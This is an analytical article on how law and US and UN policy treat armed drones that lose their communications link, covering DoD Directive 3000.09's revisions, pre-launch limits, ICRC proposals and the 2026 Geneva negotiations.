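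The duty to call off an attack depends largely on what "becomes apparent" to the pilot. A pilot with a working link who sees a full bus pull up beside the lorry the drone has locked on to may have to call off the attack. If the link has failed, the pilot sees nothing new and couldn't send the order anyway, so it is hard to argue that the pilot breaches the duty at that moment. Any breach must have occurred earlier, in the decision to lock on from that distance, with that weapon, where jamming was likely. A commander whose unit loses about 31 percent of its sorties to jamming, as Jajcay's did, can hardly call an outage unforeseeable.

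The duty applies again as soon as the picture returns. An operator who spots a bystander with four seconds left must try to abort if the drone still accepts the order, even if the attempt will probably come too late. The customary form of the rule, which binds all states, requires everything feasible, so an operator who needed five seconds to understand the scene and had only four has probably not broken it.

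### The sentence that disappeared

The US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and replaced by a new version in 2023. Both versions distinguish autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, from semi-autonomous weapons, which should attack only targets an operator has selected.

The 2012 text required designers to ensure that, during "degraded or lost communications", semi-autonomous weapons for uncrewed platforms would not select and attack anything an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 text has no such sentence.

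The sentence may have been deleted to keep the directive adaptable, though on its own the deletion looks like permission for a jammed drone to search for targets. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification study, had the task of updating the directive at the Pentagon in 2022. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the current version was written to adapt to new technologies. Such a text might omit a rule about one kind of failure in one class of weapon, but Horowitz has an interest in defending the directive, and his published remarks don't mention the missing sentence. Human Rights Watch has warned about gaps in accountability for AI weapons, as JURIST notes in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), and anyone who shares that worry has reason to regret the loss of a clear prohibition.

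The structure of the two documents suggests that the deletion changed less than it seems. In 2012 the sentence was one of the conditions for approving a weapon through ordinary procedures. A weapon that didn't meet those conditions needed the consent of three senior officials before development and again before it entered service, so a drone that chose new targets after losing its link was not banned outright. In 2023 the department exempted semi-autonomous weapons from this senior review only if they had no mode intended for autonomous operation. A drone with a "search when jammed" mode would still need that review.

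The 2023 version did remove a simple test. Under the 2012 version, an official could cut the link and see whether the weapon attacked something new, whatever its designers had intended. The 2023 exemption depends on intended modes. If faulty software makes a jammed drone pick a new target, that counts as a failure, and designers have to reduce the risk of such failures to "acceptable levels". Under a clause added in 2023, this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. Both versions list jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure.

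The department tightened the rules elsewhere. In 2012, a weapon that couldn't finish an attack within the time its commander intended had to end the attack or "seek" more input from the operator before continuing. The 2023 rule also applies when the weapon can't finish within the intended geographic area or other operational constraints, and it requires the weapon to "obtain" the input. A jammed drone can seek input but can't receive it, so under the 2023 rule it must end the attack.

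However, losing the link does not by itself trigger this rule. A locked drone 12 seconds from its target is probably still within its time and area limits, and may continue. The directive leaves the commander to decide whether to add a constraint such as "no more than 15 seconds since last contact", which would require the drone to break off when the time ran out.

Both versions require an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2023 version adds an example relevant to the return of control: the interface could clearly indicate which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Such a display might have helped the Global Hawk crew that sent the wrong command in 2021, but the directive does not apply to unarmed aircraft.

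### Three drones without a link

The 2023 definitions give a fairly clear first answer for each of three situations:

| After the link fails | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The drone follows a target its operator had locked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The drone finds and attacks a new target | Autonomous | Yes, with narrow exceptions |
| A weapon that selects its own targets loses its supervisor | Still operator-supervised autonomous | Not if it defends certain sites or vehicles against equipment |

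The first answer is the firmest, because the department lists terminal guidance towards selected targets as an example of semi-autonomy. The classification depends on who chose the target, not on whether anyone can still stop the attack, so a drone 40 seconds from impact with a dead link is in the same class as one whose pilot can call off the attack at any moment. The operator's intention also matters. If the tracking software slips from one parked car to the next, as it might on the systems that Ukrainian pilots describe, the drone hits something nobody selected but is still semi-autonomous. The department would call the result an "unintended engagement".

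A target the operator has already chosen is also harder to distinguish from a new one than the definitions imply. The department counts missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the likelihood that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. Suppose an operator chooses a lorry, the link fails before the lock, and the drone then locks onto a lorry near the same place. If five seconds have passed, it is probably the same lorry, but in 40 seconds a lorry driving at 36 km/h travels 400 metres, and another may have taken its place. The directive sets no time limit on the operator's choice.

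The department closed one loophole in 2023 by defining a "specific target group", which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a type of tank. A drone therefore doesn't count as semi-autonomous if its operator only chooses a model of tank before the link fails and leaves the software to find one.

The definitions are hardest to apply in the third situation. An operator-supervised weapon is one designed so that people can stop it before it does unacceptable damage, even when the weapon has failed. Lost communications are a listed cause of failure, and they also remove the means of stopping the weapon. On a strict reading, a weapon whose only off switch works over a radio that an enemy can jam was never operator-supervised, though on a looser reading it still counts because its designers meant it to have a supervisor.

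This matters more now than it did in 2012, when supervised weapons could skip senior review if they defended crewed bases or platforms, where the supervisor would often be close by. The 2023 exemption also covers weapons stationed away from the base they protect and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Their supervisors are more likely to depend on a remote link. The exemption applies only when the targets are equipment, which reduces the danger to people but does not remove it.

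The directive doesn't apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. An American FPV drone that a pilot steers all the way to the target might therefore be exempt, particularly if it is controlled through a fibre-optic cable, but the same drone with a target lock would probably be covered. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than starting again. A separate category for weapons that nobody can stop, regardless of who or what chose the target, would be a good first change.

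### An update due in September

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue a revised directive and ordered it to review the directive every year after that. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the department has issued a new text, and therefore whether a rule on lost communications has returned. A classified annex to the memorandum was due at the same time, so part of the answer may never become public.

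The memorandum sets two requirements that can conflict when a drone loses its link. AI systems for national security must be controllable, which the White House defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. An operator who has lost the link can do neither. The systems must also be robust, meaning that they keep performing in varied circumstances, including outside their intended operating conditions. A drone that finishes its attack under jamming is robust, but it is not controllable during those seconds.

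Another clause favours robustness by requiring agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend. It may be aimed mainly at suppliers, but an enemy with a jammer can disable any drone that breaks off its mission when it loses contact.

A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". If "in the loop" means that a person must act before the weapon can proceed, neither version of the directive requires it. Both call for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a person can exercise before launch, and both allow weapons that select and attack targets without further human action.

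The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would prohibit the military from using AI to plan attacks without the same "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define those levels either. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it. It would also require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. These reports could help fill the gap in the records of lost links, but they might not cover a drone that hit the wrong car after a target lock, because such a drone is only semi-autonomous.

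Any new wording would soon matter in practice. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together US military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). By December, the Pentagon had set near-term deadlines for organising it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's crews will presumably have to operate against opponents who jam their signals.

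### Limits set before launch

Before launch, commanders can restrict a weapon to certain targets, areas and times. Governments disagree about whether such limits can replace a person who can intervene.

Those who think so can compare the drone to artillery. A crew cannot recall a shell after firing it, but the law of war does not forbid firing it if the crew took proper precautions. A commander who has chosen the target, place and time of a drone attack has arguably made the same kind of decision. In a transcript published by the United Nations, Türkiye told other governments that references to human control in their draft should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia argued in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control.

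The comparison between a disconnected drone and an artillery shell works best for a short attack on something that can't move. A shell is usually in the air for little more than a minute and can't change where it will land. A drone that searches for half an hour may encounter people and vehicles that were nowhere near when the commander set its limits. The attacker's duty to choose suitable weapons and methods is also a reason not to give up a usable link merely for convenience.

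The *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional December draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), proposes that states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. States should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

That "and/or" matters when a link fails. A weapon with a timer that shuts it down would comply, and the timer would work without a link. A weapon with only a remote off switch would also seem to comply, even though nobody could switch it off while it was being jammed. A government could object that a switch that fails under jamming does not work "in a timely manner", but the draft doesn't settle the point.

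Time limits and area limits also protect people in different ways. If a drone locked onto a target flies at 25 metres per second and may continue for at most 15 seconds after losing contact, it can finish its attack only from within 375 metres. A pedestrian could walk 21 metres in that time, so the operator's last picture is still somewhat useful. Confining the drone to a square one kilometre wide does much less to keep the picture current, since a bus at 50 km/h can cross the square in 72 seconds. The area limit does restrict where a mistake can happen, which helps in a minefield but hardly at all in a town.

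### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules that add to existing law. It warns in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what they will strike. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains more detailed proposals.

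One proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then goes back to carrying only civilians before the strike. A weapon that nobody can update would attack the bus based on outdated information. A tank does not become a civilian object in this way, so outdated information is less dangerous. Civilians may still have moved close to the tank, however, and the duty to avoid excessive harm to them remains.

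The ICRC would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It says it is difficult to imagine realistic fighting in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law, because people can be wounded or surrender. An operator with a live picture might notice such a change, but can't act on it once the connection is lost.

Both proposals would make losing the link less harmful by keeping autonomous weapons away from targets whose status changes quickly, but neither would require an unbroken link.

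The new rules would also leave out what is probably the most common attack after a lost link, in which a pilot marks a target, such as a minivan, and the drone follows it through jamming. The December draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Because the pilot selected the minivan, the attack would fall under the ordinary law of war instead. But a weapon would still be covered if a person only described a type of target in advance, since under the draft, setting the target's parameters does not take a weapon out of the category. The AI version of the Molniya would therefore be covered if it works as Ukrainian officials describe.

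### Continuing the attack or breaking it off

Supporters of letting drones continue without a link argue from military need. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that US policy has to take account of what adversaries are doing, because US forces will have to respond to their new capabilities. If every drone had to break off when it lost contact, a jammer would protect any target near it, including a lawful one. Russia also makes a humanitarian argument, telling the United Nations that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm. This claim has some merit for a drone already locked onto a target, since one that cannot guide itself comes down wherever it is when it loses its signal, with its explosive aboard. The claim is much weaker for a drone that searches for a new target after losing contact.

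The case for requiring a continuous radio link starts with human control. Austria told the same meeting that people "must always remain in control" of autonomous weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS he worries that killing, and then going to war, will become easier once AI takes people out of the decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said that "lethal decisions require a conscience". None of them specified such a link, but requiring a weapon to break off without one would be the most direct way to put their principle into effect.

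Unlike an abort button, such a rule doesn't depend on how fast the operator reacts. In the eight-second outage, the operator could not send an abort order in time. A drone that broke off after five seconds without contact would have done so 175 metres from the target, without anyone having to assess the situation and decide in the last four seconds.

The enemy could then stop attacks by jamming, and an armed drone would still have to come down somewhere. A fibre-optic cable largely avoids these problems.

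The two sides are furthest apart over weapons that search. If a drone has locked onto a bunker and is two seconds from impact when the link fails, a tether gives little protection, because even a connected operator could hardly have stopped it. Artillery is a poor precedent for a drone that may search for half an hour, since the operator's last look at the scene is nearly useless by the end. A limit on the time since last contact would treat these two cases differently without requiring agreement on what "autonomous" means.

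### The outcome in Geneva

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria complained to the United Nations that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. The December wording on deactivation may therefore have changed too.

The next step was the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which these talks take place. Decisions there require consensus, so a single state can block one. Løvold (2026), who wants a treaty, describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At around two in the morning on 21 November, delegates had a text under which they would "negotiate" an instrument including prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate"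 and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, according to JURIST, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

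A binding UN rule on what a weapon must do when its link fails is therefore unlikely before the end of 2028. The rule would not apply to a drone following a target its pilot had already locked, unless governments widen the definition.
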